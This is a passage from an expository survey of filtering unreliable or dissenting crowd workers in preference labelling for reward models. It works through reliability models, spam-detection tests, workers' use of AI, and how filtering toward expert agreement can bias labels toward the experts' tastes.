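All these models assume that everyone judges by the same rewards, so they treat disagreement with the crowd as error. They can even rate a dissenting worker as less reliable than a careless one. Suppose the reward gap is 1 on seven pairs and 2 on three others, where it is larger because most people strongly prefer short answers. A careful worker who likes detail agrees with the crowd on the first seven pairs and disagrees on the other three. A careless worker also agrees on 70% of pairs, but is equally likely to make a mistake on small and large gaps. At the initial weight of 1/4, the careful worker gets a reliability of 0.11 and the careless one gets 0.55 on average.

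When most workers make the same mistake, a model that estimates reliability from the labels alone rates them as reliable because they agree with each other. In OpenAI's first summarisation project, most workers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. Such a model would probably have given copied text high rewards and given lower reliabilities to workers who judged the summaries properly.

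A single reliability score per worker also misses differences between subjects. A pharmacist may be an excellent judge of answers about drug doses and a poor judge of code. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers for a virtual robot, each of whom judged some kinds of movement well and others badly. Sending each question to the best teacher for it gave the robot an average walking score of 890, compared with 259 when teachers were chosen at random. But the program was given each teacher's strengths in advance. With real workers, a developer would have to estimate each worker's reliability in each subject, with even fewer labels for each estimate.

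### When most pairs have one label

The average photograph in FaceAge appeared in about 55 comparisons, but a model response in a preference dataset may appear in only one. That comparison may also have only one label, as most did in Stiennon and colleagues' project. Giving each response its own reward is then useless for estimating reliability, because the chosen response always gets the higher reward and every worker appears perfectly reliable.

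A reward model avoids this by calculating the reward from the text. If it learns from one worker's labels that an answer with a wrong date is worse, it can apply this to answers that another worker has compared. The developer can then use the reward model's scores in the Boltzmann-rational formula and fit the model and the workers' reliabilities together. According to Hosseini and colleagues, several recent methods for language models do something similar. One of them, RE-PO, estimates how reliable each worker is and how likely each label is to be correct, then adjusts how much each label influences training.

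A large reward model can also memorise individual labels, including random ones, which would make a random clicker's choices match its scores. A developer can avoid this by judging each worker on pairs left out of the reward model's training. Judging by text also brings back the problem of shortcuts, because workers who always pick the longer response will appear reliable if the reward model has learned to favour length.

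The simplest way to get overlap is to pay for more labels on each pair. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) had everyone in a simulated crowd label every pair of robot movements. They measured how each person's votes varied with everyone else's, then used the strongest shared pattern (the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix) to weight each person. This extends the calculation for Ana, Ben and Chloe to a larger group. The weighted vote gives one label per pair for training a reward model.

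The team simulated 100 crowds of 7 people, 100 of 11 and 100 of 15. Most of the people made mistakes on 15% to 40% of pairs. The weighted vote had fewer errors than a simple majority vote in about 90% of crowds. The improvement was usually under 4 percentage points and was largest when some people were much more accurate than others.

The same weights can reveal a minority with different preferences. In another simulation, 11 people wanted a hopping robot to move forward fast and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the minority's weights were below 0 and the majority's were above 0. With 150 people, 40 of them in the minority, a standard clustering method found the two groups without needing the number of groups as an input. Voting separately within each group then recovered that group's preferences with about 1% error or less, so a developer could train a reward model for each group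 and keep everybody's labels.

Later in training, the robot had learned to do both things well. The groups mostly agreed about which movements were better, so the weights no longer separated them. The method can detect a minority only from pairs on which it disagrees with the majority. The larger obstacle is the amount of labeling work, since collecting 15 labels per pair takes 15 times as much work as collecting one. Chhan and colleagues also haven't tested the method with real people.

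### Reversing labels from unreliable workers

Hosseini and colleagues' method, also for simulated robots, has only one worker label each pair. It uses the Boltzmann-rational formula to train a shared reward model together with a reliability value for each worker, which can be positive or negative. If a worker's choices consistently oppose the reward model's scores, their reliability becomes negative and the training reverses their labels.

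A wrong sign would train the robot to do the opposite of what people want. Training therefore starts with the reward model at exactly 0 for every movement and all workers at the same reliability. The first training step is then close to an equal vote, so the majority sets the sign. The table shows how often the reward model ended up with the right sign over 200 simulated runs.

| Four simulated workers | All rewards start at 0 | Large random starting rewards |
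|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

The large random start is an extreme case. When reliable workers were in the majority and starting rewards varied about as much as an ordinary neural network's would, at least 92% of runs still reached the right solution. If most workers shared a mistaken view, the method would treat that view as correct and reverse the labels of those who were right.

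When three workers were reliable and a fourth reversed every answer, a robot trained with the method succeeded at an object-sweeping task about 85% of the time. A robot trained with PEBBLE, which the method builds on and which treats all labels equally, almost never succeeded. The gap was smaller when the fourth worker chose at random, because random labels harmed PEBBLE's performance less.

These results are encouraging for a small team of workers with many labels each, but reliability estimates would be much noisier in a project with hundreds of workers and a few dozen labels apiece. The proof about overlap doesn't cover the robot experiments, because no two workers labelled the same pair. The method relies on the shared reward model to connect the workers, which worked in these simulations.

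Reversal is also risky when workers disagree about taste. If most people prefer short answers and one careful worker consistently prefers long ones, a negative reliability turns that worker's labels into extra votes for short answers. Removing the worker would not misrepresent their opinion. Before reversing anyone's labels, a developer should therefore read some of the choices to see whether the worker misunderstood the question.

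### Using two models of different quality

Ordinary chatbot users choose their own questions, so no two of them label the same pair. Cai and Li suggest producing the two responses with models of different quality. How often a user chooses the stronger model then works like a reference-preference rate, and gives an estimate of the user's attentiveness η:

P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

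Here μ is how often fully attentive users would choose the stronger model on average. If μ is 74% and a user chooses the stronger model 31 times out of 50 (62%), their estimated attentiveness is (0.62 − 0.5) / (0.74 − 0.5), or 0.5. The standard error is almost 0.3, so Cai and Li use EM to improve the estimate with information from other users. They estimate how attentiveness varies across all users, combine this with each user's own choices, and repeat.

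μ can't be estimated from the choices alone. A fully attentive user with μ at 60% chooses the stronger model as often as a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 and μ at 100%. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate μ. With 40 pairs and a true μ of 74%, the estimate could easily be off by 10 points. An error like that would make every user look more or less attentive than they are, but it wouldn't change their order if μ is the same for everyone and each has made the same number of choices.

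In the main experiments, 400 simulated users labelled 50 pairs each. An existing reward model supplied the attentive choices and a coin toss supplied the rest. Cai and Li kept the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness and trained a language model on their labels. They then measured how often its responses beat those of the model before training.

| How often attentive users prefer the stronger model | Trained on all labels | Trained on the top 80% of users | Filtered by true attentiveness |
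|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped only when the two models differed in quality, as the formula predicts. One reward model generated all the attentive choices, so the simulated users did not differ in taste. Real users could choose the weaker model for its style, and this method would then class them as careless.

Users also ask different kinds of questions. Someone who mostly asks for simple facts may see two equally good answers nearly every time. If that person would choose the stronger model 55% of the time when fully attentive, but the developer assumes 74%, the developer will estimate their attentiveness at only about 0.2. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for their prompts, which requires an estimate of μ for each group or kind of prompt.

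## Which workers filters miss and which they wrongly remove

Agreement rates, consistency checks and reliability models all produce a score for each worker, and a developer can remove the workers with the lowest scores. Checking whether those workers are the spammers requires a dataset that identifies the spammers and includes their answers, but few teams keep those answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found only two they could use, neither of which contains comparisons. The preference datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2 don't identify spammers, and the data from an older crowdsourced preference test are no longer available.

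### Filters tested on known spammers

In the first dataset, called DICES-350, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. Its creators had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. In the second, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 survey questions about their experience of crowd work on a seven-point scale, and the researchers had marked 40 of the workers as spammers.

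Fleisig and colleagues scored every worker in four ways. MACE estimates how often a worker gives a real answer instead of following a habit. CrowdTruth measures how closely a worker's answers match other workers' answers, and gives less weight to items that many workers disagree on. The third score was the worker's average Cohen's kappa with the other workers, and the fourth was a random number. The team then removed increasing numbers of the lowest scorers and counted how many workers each filter had classified correctly.

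A filter that removes nobody classifies every genuine worker correctly, so its accuracy is 85% on DICES and 81% on the survey. Removing a person raises accuracy only if that person is a spammer. On the survey, no filter did better than removing nobody, so at least half of the people removed were genuine at every cutoff. On DICES, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody when they removed less than 10% of people, and they did best at 2–4%. But removing 4% of the 123 people in DICES removes only five, so even a perfect filter would miss 14 of the 19 spammers at that cutoff.

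The team also measured how far the average label on each item was from the genuine workers' average. On the survey, removing fewer than 5% of workers hardly changed this error, and removing more increased it. On DICES, CrowdTruth increased the error much faster than the other methods. It also quickly reduced the variety of answers to each item, because it scores workers by similarity and so gives low scores to people with unusual opinions.

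Most spammers gave answers about as varied as everyone else's and got similar scores. The ones who stood out, mainly on DICES, varied their answers unusually little. Fleisig and colleagues concluded that identifiable spammers are less random than genuine workers. This may be partly because the datasets' creators looked at answers, as well as attention checks and other records, to find spammers, and a long run of identical answers is easier to notice than random clicking.

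The team then replaced the real spammers with artificial ones. All three scoring methods detected random spammers well, but spammers who always gave the dataset's most common answer were much harder to find. MACE identified all of them on DICES. It failed on the survey because most questions had the same most common answer, so a spammer who always gave that answer appeared to be right nearly every time.

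CrowdTruth and kappa missed these fixed-answer spammers on both datasets. The kappa result is odd, because someone who never varies their answer has a kappa of 0 with anyone whose answers vary. When two spammers both repeat the same single answer, the formula gives 0/0, so the result may depend on how the software handles that case. Developers should check how their software handles it before filtering by kappa.

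### What carries over to comparisons

In a rating task, a worker can often agree with others by always giving the most common answer. Suppose 70% of all ratings are "not harmful". A worker who always gives that rating agrees with the average colleague 70% of the time. Two workers who each choose it 70% of the time, independently of each other, agree only 58% of the time.

When responses are randomly placed on the left or right, always clicking left produces only chance agreement, so filters should catch this kind of spammer more easily than Fleisig and colleagues' results suggest. But shuffling doesn't affect someone who always chooses the longer response. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a set of comparisons between outputs of different quality, the longer output was also the better one 99.3% of the time. A worker who looked only at length would therefore score far higher than the people who judged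 the outputs, who chose the better one 66.9% of the time.

In a follow-up, 12 of the original judges repeated 300 of the comparisons with a new version of the weaker output that was longer than the better one. They chose the better output 44% of the time, down from about 70%. Part of this change may be reasonable, since a longer output can contain more useful analysis.

Length matters less in other datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest tendency to choose longer responses. In *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese-language project, people tended to choose the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

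Even a modest tendency to prefer longer responses is enough to hide a worker who uses length as a shortcut. If most workers choose the longer response on 60% of pairs, someone who always chooses it agrees with them 60% of the time. If careful workers agree with one another 65% of the time, distinguishing this worker from a careful one takes about 1,000 comparisons at 5% error rates, compared with about 115 for a random clicker.

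*BA-DPO* (2026) describes a way to keep such workers by estimating each one's bias towards a feature the developer names, such as length, and correcting for it during training. In the experiments, correcting for length left a bias towards a second feature in place, so a developer has to know which features to name. The correction also treats a considered preference for detail the same as the use of length as a shortcut.

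The risk to dissenting workers probably carries over to comparisons, since agreement filters work the same way there. The 5% limit is less certain to carry over, because it comes from two datasets in which 15% and 19% of people were spammers. On a platform where a third of workers click at random, a developer would have good reason to remove far more than 5%.

### Removing inconsistent raters

A filter based on consistency doesn't need to compare workers with one another, but it may still remove people with some opinions more often than others. Ghafouri and colleagues tested one on ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various requests. They split about 100 raters at the median into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent half gave ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher on a 100-point scale.

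The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents them as the effect of filtering. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

The team also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and recording whether most gave a harm rating above 50. The paper's figure of 18.6% of majority verdicts flipped comes from these panels. An appendix lists 17 flips when the panels came only from the consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. The team did not run the same comparison with a randomly chosen half, which would have shown how many verdicts flip just because the pool is different. Requests near the cutoff can flip after a very small change.

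When filtering out the less consistent raters changes a verdict, the change doesn't show which verdict is right. Suppose ten people rate a request and four of them, including three from the more consistent half, consider it harmful. The whole group votes six to four that the request is not harmful, but the consistent half votes three to two that it is. Filtering corrected a mistake if the inconsistent raters were careless, but introduced one if they noticed that the person was asking for safety advice. The ratings could be identical in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence, such as the raters' reasons or a specialist's review of the request.

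The way the team measured inconsistency makes the second possibility more likely than it might seem. They grouped requests into themes and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of the same person's ratings. But requests on one theme can differ widely in how harmful they are. A privacy theme could include a question about hiding your own address and a request for a stranger's address. A careful rater might give these 5 and 95 and look inconsistent, while someone who gives 90 to anything about privacy would look consistent. This could also help explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher ratings.

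Raters' scores varied smoothly, with no clear line between good and bad raters. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

We can also learn little about comparisons from these results. Someone who rates everything 13 points lower than other people will still choose the same response from a pair, because the difference cancels out. The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States rated requests in English, not model responses.

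Careful workers can be inconsistent in comparisons too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons three days later without seeing their first answers, and they preferred the same response on 68% of 75 comparisons. A rule that dropped everyone who agreed with themselves less than 70% of the time could easily have removed several of them. "Slightly better" choices were the least stable, so the team tested models only on the "much better" choices, which discarded weak labels without removing the people who gave them.

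### Whether disagreement comes from the pair, the worker or the question

A low agreement score justifies removing a worker only if the worker caused the disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this by changing the question while keeping the people and responses the same. They had 33 graduate students label 720 comparisons from Anthropic's early preference dataset, with two students per comparison. The students rated each response from 1 to 5 on one occasion and compared the two responses on another. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

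Direct comparisons and separate ratings produced similar levels of agreement between students. Two students made the same choice (A, B or neither) on 59% of direct comparisons, and their separate ratings implied the same choice 54% of the time. But a student's direct comparison matched the preference implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, about as often as two students agreed on a direct comparison. Most of these mismatches involved a "neither", and students reversed their preference between A and B in only 12% of cases.

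The team called an item ambiguous if two students' scores were at least three points apart. Of the separate ratings, 9.8% were ambiguous, as were 13% of the comparisons, but these were mostly different items, with an overlap of 0.25 (1 would mean the two sets were identical). Disagreement on an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with disagreement on it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that disagreement depends more on how the task is set up than on the items.

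The data support a weaker conclusion. If the two formats were unrelated, the overlap would be between 0.11 and 0.15, so some items seem to be hard in both. With only two students per item, one careless or undecided answer can make an ordinary item look ambiguous. The students never repeated a task in the same format, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from the students' ordinary inconsistency. Given the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the apparent format effect.

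Either explanation is a reason not to remove a worker over a few disagreements, because the same person might have agreed in another format or on another day. Removing the ambiguous comparisons raised kappa from 0.43 to 0.72, but deleting the largest disagreements almost automatically raises agreement.

### Workers who use AI to answer

A filter may score a worker who pastes each comparison into a chatbot higher than one who reads carefully. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, studied this with MultiPref, a dataset in which two ordinary workers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. GPT-4's choices were more closely related to the human choices than two experts' choices were to each other.

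How often workers use AI depends heavily on the task. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that about a third of workers on Prolific used AI to summarise scientific abstracts. They chose this task because it is tedious for people and easy for AI. The AI-written summaries kept more of the important keywords than human-written ones but were more alike. In a second experiment, asking workers not to use AI and showing the text as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%.

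The best evidence on ordinary tasks is much more reassuring. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with their Prolific records. About 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the affected submissions, and without them the rate was 0.4%.

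That rate could underestimate AI use in preference labelling. Most of the 408 people also used other AI services, which the team couldn't observe, and AI use was more common in longer and better-paid studies. About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or other short answers, but Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended text. Researchers approved 99.6% of the affected submissions, almost the same rate as the rest. They also paid for all 60 submissions to studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

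Ordinary attention checks won't help much against workers who use AI models. Xu and Malkin note that the models can pass these checks, perhaps more reliably than people, and found copying and pasting to be a more useful signal. A worker in a preference task doesn't need to paste anything into the task, but copying both responses before every choice would still be suspicious.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues' method measures the information in a worker's choices that an AI model wouldn't provide. The developer has a model label the same comparisons, then groups them by the model's choice. Within each group, the method calculates how often the worker agrees with another worker on the same comparison, and subtracts how often their answers match on different comparisons.

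Suppose the model chose response A on every pair in a group. On half of these pairs, people choose A 90% of the time, and on the other half they are evenly split.

| | Careful worker | Worker who copies the model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a colleague on the same pair | 66% | 70% |
| Matches a colleague's answer to a different pair | 58% | 70% |
| Score | 8 points | 0 points |

The copier has the higher agreement rate but scores 0 because they give the same answer for every pair. The careful worker earns points for agreeing with colleagues about which pairs are clear and which are doubtful.

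The team tested the method by replacing some real workers in MultiPref with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4, some chose at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows the probability that each method gave a real worker a higher score than a cheater, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Method | Average | Result in a bad trial (10th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
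| Agreement with other workers | 65% | 40% |
| Dawid and Skene's model | 68% | 41% |
| Zhang, Pang and colleagues' method | 85% | 77% |

In a bad trial, the first two methods were worse than guessing, so a developer who used them would have removed mostly real workers. Dawid and Skene's model often did better when there were no AI users, so the new method supplements the older checks rather than replacing them.

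The simulation favoured the new method because the cheaters and the developer used the same AI model. If a cheater uses a different model, that model's choices may contain patterns that the developer's model doesn't reproduce, and the cheater gets credit for them. An honest worker whose taste matches the developer's model will get a low score. The method is therefore better for choosing whose work to investigate than for banning workers automatically.

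Workers can also be influenced by AI without copying it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 workers labelled subjective material, some with suggestions from a model. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, and their labels as a group moved towards the model's. They felt more confident but didn't work faster. A worker who reads both responses and then asks a chatbot for a second opinion could be influenced in the same way, and response times wouldn't reveal it.

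### Spam and mistaken bans at Scale AI

Reports from 2025 about the labelling company Scale AI suggest that a large operation can miss spammers while banning genuine workers. *Inc.* magazine obtained internal documents about a programme that used supposed subject experts to help train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore's account of the magazine's findings, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (2025), the documents describe contributors submitting gibberish, false information and AI-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024.

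Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers still got paid and that some returned after a ban by disguising their location. One said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees the work required. A Scale AI spokesperson replied that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards" to remove spam before customers received the work. The reports don't show how much spam reached Google, or whether any of it was in preference labels.

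In some memos, the company called for rejecting or removing contributors from entire countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This is a crude filter. Even if 30% of a country's contributors were spammers, removing all of them would lose seven genuine contributors for every three spammers. In a preference dataset, it would also remove whatever tastes were more common in that country.

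*Business Insider* found that Scale AI had left project files open to anyone with the link. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (2025) summarises the findings, which covered 85 documents. The files included a list titled "Good and Bad Folks" and described some workers as "mistakenly banned", so the company had discovered at least some of its errors. A developer can find more of these errors if it keeps the labels of workers it removes, lets them appeal, and has someone reread their choices.

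## How filtering toward expert agreement overfits to the experts

Experts disagree with one another, so even an excellent worker will often disagree with an expert. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points) on one set of summaries, and workers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points). If a developer keeps removing workers until the rest match the experts far more often than the experts match one another, the remaining workers will probably share the experts' mistakes and tastes.

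### How often a perfect worker would agree with an expert

Suppose two researchers each choose the better summary with probability a and make their mistakes independently. The agreement formula then gives:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73

Solving this gives a ≈ 0.84. A worker who was always right would agree with either researcher only 84% of the time, because the researcher would be wrong the rest of the time.

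Over 100 comparisons, the researcher makes about 16 mistakes. A worker who agrees with the researcher on 94 of the comparisons must have repeated at least ten of those mistakes, so their accuracy is at most 90%. A worker who makes no mistakes would agree with the researcher only about 84% of the time. A pass mark of 90% agreement would reject that worker about five times in six on a 50-comparison test, and almost always on a 200-comparison test.

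The 84% ceiling is a rough estimate. The ±4 points are one standard error, so the researchers' true agreement could easily be anywhere from 65% to 81%, which would put the ceiling between 77% and 89%. The ceiling also depends on how hard the comparisons are. The researchers agreed 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, which gives ceilings of 77% and 89%.

If the comparisons within a set vary in difficulty, the ceiling is lower. For example, if the researchers always got a third of the pairs right and found the rest equally hard, 73% agreement would imply a ceiling of 81%. Mistakes that the researchers share also lower it, because they raise the researchers' agreement without making them more accurate. If one researcher is more accurate than the other, a perfect worker will agree more often with that researcher. The calculation also assumes that one summary really is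 better. Where the choice is a matter of taste, a worker above the ceiling shares the expert's taste rather than the expert's mistakes.

The workers' 77% is below the ceiling, so it isn't evidence that they had learned the researchers' mistakes. Taken literally, the formula implies that the workers were 90% accurate, which is better than the researchers who trained them. Chance is a more likely explanation, since the gap between 77% and 73% is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points. The workers may also have learned what the researchers had in common without picking up each one's quirks.

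The formula can't be used to estimate accuracy from the researchers' 95% agreement after discussion, because their two answers are no longer independent. Discussion can correct an oversight, such as a missed detail in the post, but it can also lead one person to defer to another.

To raise the ceiling without discussion among experts, a developer can have two experts answer separately and test workers only on the pairs where the experts agree. With two experts who are each 84% accurate, the shared answer is right 96% of the time. Taking the majority answer of three such experts keeps every pair and is right 93% of the time. Both methods make the test fairer to good workers, but they don't remove mistakes or tastes that all the experts share.

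### Choosing workers for their luck

A developer tests 50 workers on 50 comparisons each and keeps the ten who agree most often with the experts. If every worker's true agreement rate is 73%, those ten will still average about 82% on the test, because they happened to get comparisons that suited them or to repeat the experts' mistakes. On the next batch, their agreement will fall back to about 73%. The developer has lost 40 workers without improving agreement, although the test results seem to show a gain of nine points.

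A longer test reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With 200 comparisons each, the best ten would still score about 77%.

Real workers do differ. If their true agreement rates varied around 73% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best ten on the 50-comparison test would score about 83%, then average about 76% on new comparisons. About seven points of their ten-point lead over the average would be luck. A developer therefore needs new comparisons to find out how good the chosen workers are.

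*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) gives a similar warning about emotion labelling. Restricting the data to a subset raised a measure of agreement between two annotators from 0.38 to 0.49. The paper treats the higher figure as describing the subset, not as a corrected figure for the whole dataset.

### Choosing workers for their taste

Longer tests select workers by taste more precisely. In an example where all the workers are careful, six in ten share the experts' preference for short answers and the other four prefer detail. On 30% of the pairs, the expert chooses a short answer over a detailed one. The developer uses a test long enough to make luck unimportant and removes everyone who agrees with the expert on less than 72% of the pairs.

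| Agreement with the experts | Workers who prefer short answers | Workers who prefer detail | Everyone before the filter | Everyone after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer against detailed answer (30% of pairs) | 80% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Other pairs (70%) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| All pairs | 80% | 65% | 74% | 80% |

Overall agreement rises from 74% to 80%, even though the filter has removed no careless workers and the labels on most pairs are no better than before.

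The filter changes the reward model much more than one would expect from the agreement rate. Before filtering, workers choose the short answer in 60% of the pairs where length is at issue, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41 in the Bradley-Terry model. After filtering, they choose it in 80%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. Because the gap has more than tripled, training will push the finished model more strongly towards short answers.

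A careless worker who agrees with the experts 80% of the time when paying attention, but clicks at random on half the pairs, also has an overall agreement rate of 65%. The developer can tell the two workers apart by calculating agreement separately for each kind of pair. The careless worker scores 65% on both kinds, while the worker who prefers detail scores 30% on one and 80% on the other. This works only if the developer has thought of the feature that distinguishes the two kinds of pair.

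### Where experts and ordinary readers differ

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found a difference of this kind. They showed pairs of short literary passages to 28 writers from American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes and to 516 college-educated general readers. In each pair, one passage was by an MFA-trained writer and the other was by an AI model, both in the style of the same well-known author. The readers didn't know which was which.

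When the AI models worked only from instructions and examples, the MFA-trained readers preferred the AI passage's writing in about 27% of pairs, and the general readers preferred it in about 57%. These percentages are calculated from the paper's odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, each of which is the square of the odds that the AI passage wins.

Random clicking can't explain why the general readers leaned the other way, since it only pulls a rate towards 50%. Some of them may still have been careless. Their kappa for writing quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the MFA-trained readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement because general readers have varied tastes, but inattention would also lower it.

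The experts were not neutral judges either. They had also written the human passages, although nobody judged their own. They tended to reject passages that detection software rated as likely to be AI-written, and clichés explained part of this. General readers were much less sensitive to signs of AI writing. When the team trained a model on each author's complete works, the clichés largely disappeared and both groups preferred the AI passages, the MFA-trained experts in 58% of pairs and the general readers in 70%.

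If a developer kept only the general readers who agreed with the MFA-trained ones, the reward model would learn to dislike clichés. That may suit a tool for novelists, but the labels would no longer record what general readers like. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how people build labelled datasets, calls the mismatch between professional experts and a system's actual users a critical failure.

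*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) measured 17 features of 1,471 stories and trained a separate model for each reader to predict their preferences from those features. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how a story develops its themes and emotions. However, the critics and the ordinary readers had judged different collections of stories, on different scales. This weakens the evidence, because some of the difference between the groups may come from the stories or from how readers were asked to judge them.

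The best comparison of expert and worker judgments on ordinary chatbot answers comes from the MultiPref dataset. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) kept the 2,885 answer pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two ordinary workers also agreed with each other. The experts' judgment differed from the workers' on 23.6% of these pairs. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the remaining disagreements one group called the pair a tie.

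These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from expertise. Across the full dataset, the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of comparisons. If experts vary that much, one pair could agree on an answer while another pair agrees on a different one. For example, if every expert gave the most popular answer 67% of the time and the other two answers 20% and 13% of the time, two unanimous pairs would differ on about 20% of comparisons. Jha didn't compare pairs of experts this way on MultiPref.

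Switching from the experts' labels to the workers' labels did not change the ranking of MultiPref's six models. Jha estimates that with ten models, the switch would have an 86% chance of changing the ranking. Jha also suspects that reward models learn the differences between the two groups, because they train on the individual labels. This is plausible if the groups consistently differ in taste, but scattered disagreements would partly cancel out over thousands of labels.

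An AI model isn't a neutral replacement for the expert. Jha tested three AI models as judges, and all three agreed with the workers' majority more often than with the experts', by about 4 to 7 percentage points. Checking workers against an AI model may therefore favour different tastes than checking them against experts.

### When the result depends on which expert

The choice of expert can matter as much as the choice between experts and crowds. Jha also examined MT-Bench, a set of comparisons judged both by the people who built it and by experts they recruited. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different answers 30.5% of the time, including 8.5% of the time when they named opposite winners. A worker who learned to match the builders would sometimes fail a test based on the recruited experts' answers.

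In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind such differences. Three certified psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes with a detailed scoring guide, then separately rated 360 AI responses to messages about mental health. Their agreement was poor on all eight qualities, with intraclass correlations from 0.09 to 0.30. This measure is 1 when all the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses. The psychiatrists differed most over responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and least over those about attention deficit disorder.

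One of the eight qualities was whether a response was clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 on this, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Both positions are reasonable, and a worker could learn either, but couldn't satisfy both psychiatrists.

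The psychiatrists would probably have disagreed less if they had compared pairs of responses, because differences in strictness cancel out in a comparison. The low correlations may also be partly due to the responses being similar, which left little real variation to measure. But the psychiatrists differed in more than strictness. For one, responses that scored well on empathy nearly always scored well on limits too (a correlation of 0.90), while for another the two scores were almost unrelated (0.05). Those two psychiatrists would sometimes choose different responses from a pair.

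*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that experts can write down exactly how they judge. If they can't, a developer may not be able to see which standard a filter is enforcing. In the study, nine experts scored business proposals on qualities such as market size and originality, and the researchers then tried to make a language model reproduce each expert's scores. Given no information about the expert, the model gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time and as another only 2%.

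The team next edited the model using a description of each expert's background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the match worse for seven of the nine experts, by 1 to 13 points, and better for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that some of the experts' judgement was hard to put into words, or that the experts were rationalising when they described their criteria after scoring. The method could also be at fault, because the team used a small model and an editing technique designed for inserting facts.

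If the experts' explanations are incomplete, workers can't reach very high agreement by following the written instructions alone. They have to infer the experts' habits from feedback on their answers, and they may learn to prefer bullet points as an expert does while learning how to spot errors.

### Procedures that push labels towards the developers' view

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw this risk but still set a strict standard when hiring workers for *BEAVERTAILS*, a large safety dataset from Peking University. The workers judged whether answers to provocative questions were safe, then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. To be hired, candidates had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test, and about 70 of 200 did.

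The researchers then sampled at least 10% of each batch that the labelling company had inspected, and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. They rejected every batch for the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The team said it had not demanded 100% agreement because this was unrealistic and risked "introducing further biases from the research team".

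Researchers and workers first disagreed over whether a harmless answer also had to be correct, and over how an AI assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. These disputes were not about carelessness. The team improved agreement mainly by replacing one broad question about safety with questions about 14 kinds of harm, which alone raised agreement by about 15%.

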